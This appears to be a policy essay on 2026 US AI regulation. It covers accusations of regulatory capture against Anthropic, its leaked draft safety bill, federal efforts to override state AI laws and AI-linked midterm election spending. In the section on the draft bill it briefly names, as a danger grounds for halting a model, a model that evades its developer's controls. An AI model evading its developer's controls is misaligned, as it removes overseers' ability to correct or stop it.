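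Fixed costs do burden small developers more than large ones. Suppose audits and tests cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%.

But a law can exempt smaller companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's published framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue tops $500 million or whose annual budget for AI research tops $1 billion. For a company at the $1 billion threshold, the same audits would add about 1% to research costs. Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed to new rules, but Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay to comply.

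Waiting for approval could harm competition more than paying for audits would. In August 2026 Sacks mocked proposals to test models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in line while China caught up. A six-month queue could ruin a challenger if its only good model went out of date during the wait, while the market leader would still have existing products to sell. A law could limit this harm by giving the agency a deadline.

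Sacks also thinks a law is unnecessary because customers avoid unpredictable models and courts can make a company pay for a damaging cyberattack. These incentives are real but not always strong enough. Homeland Security News Wire describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Boeing did this even though it could lose customers and be sued. No court could make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

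In November 2026 Sacks also warned of censorship, predicting that a federal AI department would block the release of models until developers dealt with its complaints about misinformation (Freedom Bunker, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). This is nearly the reverse of capture, since officials would control the companies. Congress could guard against it by letting officials block a model only for listed physical dangers, but a narrow list would also leave out unforeseen dangers.

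### Four motives for asking to be slowed down

The Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf takes the suspicions seriously. In The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, he lists four possible motives for the AI companies' request:

- They want relief from a hugely expensive race.
- They hope to form a cozy cartel with captured regulators.
- They want to head off regulation by outsiders.
- They want to emphasize their importance to national security.

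Wolf supports a slowdown anyway. The risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain, and he considers that reason enough for caution, no matter who is calling for it. Governments already regulate banking, drug manufacturing and nuclear energy because those industries can do enormous damage.

He is right that a company can profit from a rule the public needs. The motives are still worth investigating, because each would lead a company to ask for different rules. A company tired of the race would want a limit that applied equally to everyone. Companies hoping to form a cartel would want requirements that newcomers couldn't meet, and a company trying to prevent regulation would want a weak law that replaced stronger ones.

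One of Amodei's requests could serve either safety or a cartel. He wants the government to mediate, or at least permit, talks between rival companies about how fast to proceed, since such talks might otherwise break antitrust law. Erickson calls this the strongest evidence for Sacks's case, but developers who sincerely wanted to slow down together would face the same legal problem. It would be stronger evidence of a cartel if the companies used the talks to discuss prices or keep newcomers out.

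### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let a court halt a model only over an imminent risk of very great harm. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

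Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was weak. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members, one from each party, had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would override more state law and give the government less power to enforce the rules. He concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce the rules against anyone. In a later post, he pointed out that the break-in at Hugging Face would have fallen far below the draft's thresholds.

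Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a "pretty reasonable" bill when other developers had proposed none, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He suggested that Anthropic might have had a more sympathetic reason for making the bill weakest on broad rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse those powers, and the administration had already forced Anthropic to turn off its best models in June.

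Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the damage threshold came from California law and promised to revise the section on state laws. He also pointed out that the draft let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz agreed was a big improvement on earlier proposals. Sacks attacked the bill from the other side, saying its lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could harm startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report.

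The leaked draft fits the third of Wolf's motives better than the second. Weak rules do little to keep out competitors, but they help a company that would rather face one lenient federal law than several stricter state ones. Amodei's public plan six weeks later was much tougher and would let states go further. Anthropic had either changed its position or asked for less in private than it was willing to in public.

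### Separating sincerity from self-interest

A company's behavior is useful evidence of its motives only if a sincere company and a self-interested one would behave differently. Much of the evidence people cite fails this test, including the timing of Anthropic's share offering. Tech Trenches lists the company's warnings alongside its financial calendar. Anthropic released a model ten days after Amodei's September essay, published its prospectus on October 26, released more models on November 9 and began trading on November 19. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later.

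From September to November, nearly nine days in ten fell within two weeks of at least one of those events, so an essay published on a random date would probably have looked suspiciously well timed too. The blog's author admits that he can't prove anyone planned the dates. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay, but this is also hard to interpret because index funds had to buy them that day.

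Better evidence comes from what people give up, whom their preferred rules would bind, and whether they ask for the same things in private as in public. The same tests apply to opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

| | Anthropic | Opponents with money at stake |
|---|---|---|
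| **Have they accepted a cost their rivals avoided?** | Yes. It gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos, and it postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. | They have spent heavily on politics, but lighter rules would also benefit their investments. |
| **Would their preferred rules bind them?** | Yes, under the public plan. The leaked bill would bind Anthropic less. | Less than current law in some states, because they want one light federal standard. |
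| **Do they ask for the same things in private and in public?** | No. The leaked bill was weaker than the later public plan. | Not always. Some of their election advertising leaves out AI. |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the hardest person to classify. He gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wants minimal regulation. After employees objected, he withdrew from a plan to give another $25 million. On November 30 he and Altman jointly called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. He may have changed his mind, but anyone relying only on OpenAI's public statements would have been misled about where its president's money was going.

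Sacks proposed his own test. If the companies slowed down without demanding new rules, they would earn goodwill, and if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company had named a model it would delay. In November, Anthropic named one without waiting for a law. It narrowly passed Sacks's test, but he repeated the accusation.

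People who know Anthropic well tend to think it is sincere. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the reporter Reed Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a pause, agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but he thinks that by building AI themselves they make it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. Most likely, Anthropic's leaders believe the warnings and its lobbyists also protect the business. Legislators can therefore take the danger seriously without letting the company write the details of the law. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators, which would also answer Sacks's complaint that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

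Anthropic's commitment would be more convincing if the company kept to a delay after a rival released a better model. It would also help if Sacks said what evidence would persuade him. In 2025 he called loss of control a legitimate worry but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm. He still spoke of panic after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it isn't clear what evidence he would accept.

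### The attempt to override state laws

The opponents' longest campaign has been to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the Senate rejected a broad override of state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Trump tried again that December with an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws and to consider withholding federal grants from states that kept them. The order drew objections from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

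CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the Justice Department set up a team to sue states over their AI regulations, and that the team was to consult Sacks on which laws to challenge. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on AI used in decisions such as hiring and housing.

The order achieved less than its supporters hoped. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the state laws it objected to, but The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that the review was still stalled in the spring. The administration's March 2026 policy framework did not override any state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June, states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the president's warning.

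The campaign had more success in Congress, where overriding state laws became a condition for federal safety rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that combined audits of the largest developers every six months with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported a similar bargain in the Senate. Cimino defended Anthropic's draft partly by arguing that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for new rules that left the states unconstrained.

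Little of this has affected the pace of frontier AI so far. The Colorado law concerns discrimination, and many other state bills deal with deepfakes or chatbots. Overriding them would help companies that sell AI products but wouldn't bring superintelligence closer. But California's SB 53 binds frontier developers, so its survival is a better measure of whether the campaign has weakened oversight of the most dangerous models.

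### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

On September 14, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In another post he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

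Trump's reasons differ from those of his adviser, Sacks. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports. Sacks argues that the same regulation would make those companies richer by shutting out their competitors. Vice President JD Vance was closer to Sacks, and said the companies' request seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse".

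Sacks's challenge to Amodei probably didn't decide Trump's response, though Sacks had posted it only the day before. Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and had argued since then for beating China. At most, Sacks and his allies gave the president arguments for a position he already held.

Trump has consistently rejected a slower pace, but his administration has not opposed every restraint. In May, while officials were considering vetting frontier models before release, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to drug approval. The Commerce Department blocked Claude Fable in June, and 15 days after the "conspiracy" post, the leading AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House.

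### What the election money bought

Two networks of political groups made AI regulation their main cause in the November 2026 elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending and results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| **Main backers** | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and Brockman | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
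| **Spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates for Congress elected** | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| **Alex Bores's primary in New York** | About $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

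Leading the Future's higher success rate, 85% against 59%, is weak evidence of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED's reporting that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. In South Carolina, two committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

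The totals aren't strong evidence of Public First's influence either. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two major state AI laws, won House seats with its help. But Democrats were winning across the country, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several Republicans the group supported lost, so its results look much like the national swing.

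The best-known contest, the June primary in New York, is evidence against a simple link between money and votes. Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost even though the AI groups supporting him spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. His defeat may still have discouraged other legislators from taking up AI regulation. It also led safety advocates to organize more actively and Brockman to withdraw his second donation. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political groups.

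Both networks then became cautious. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's finding that they put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. That leaves too few close races to look for an effect in. Even in those races, the networks' money was small compared with the $445 million Musk spent on the elections.

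Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that candidate's support on policy, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, but by the time he won the governorship of Florida, he had come out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The group's advertising may be partly to blame. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, noted that one of its first ads, for a Texas candidate, never mentioned AI directly. Voters who liked that ad had therefore not endorsed any position on AI policy.

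The election has already weakened opponents of a slowdown in one respect. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who has not yet agreed to the changes. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Opponents can therefore keep federal law as it is by holding on to most Senate Republicans, even though the public mostly disagrees with them.
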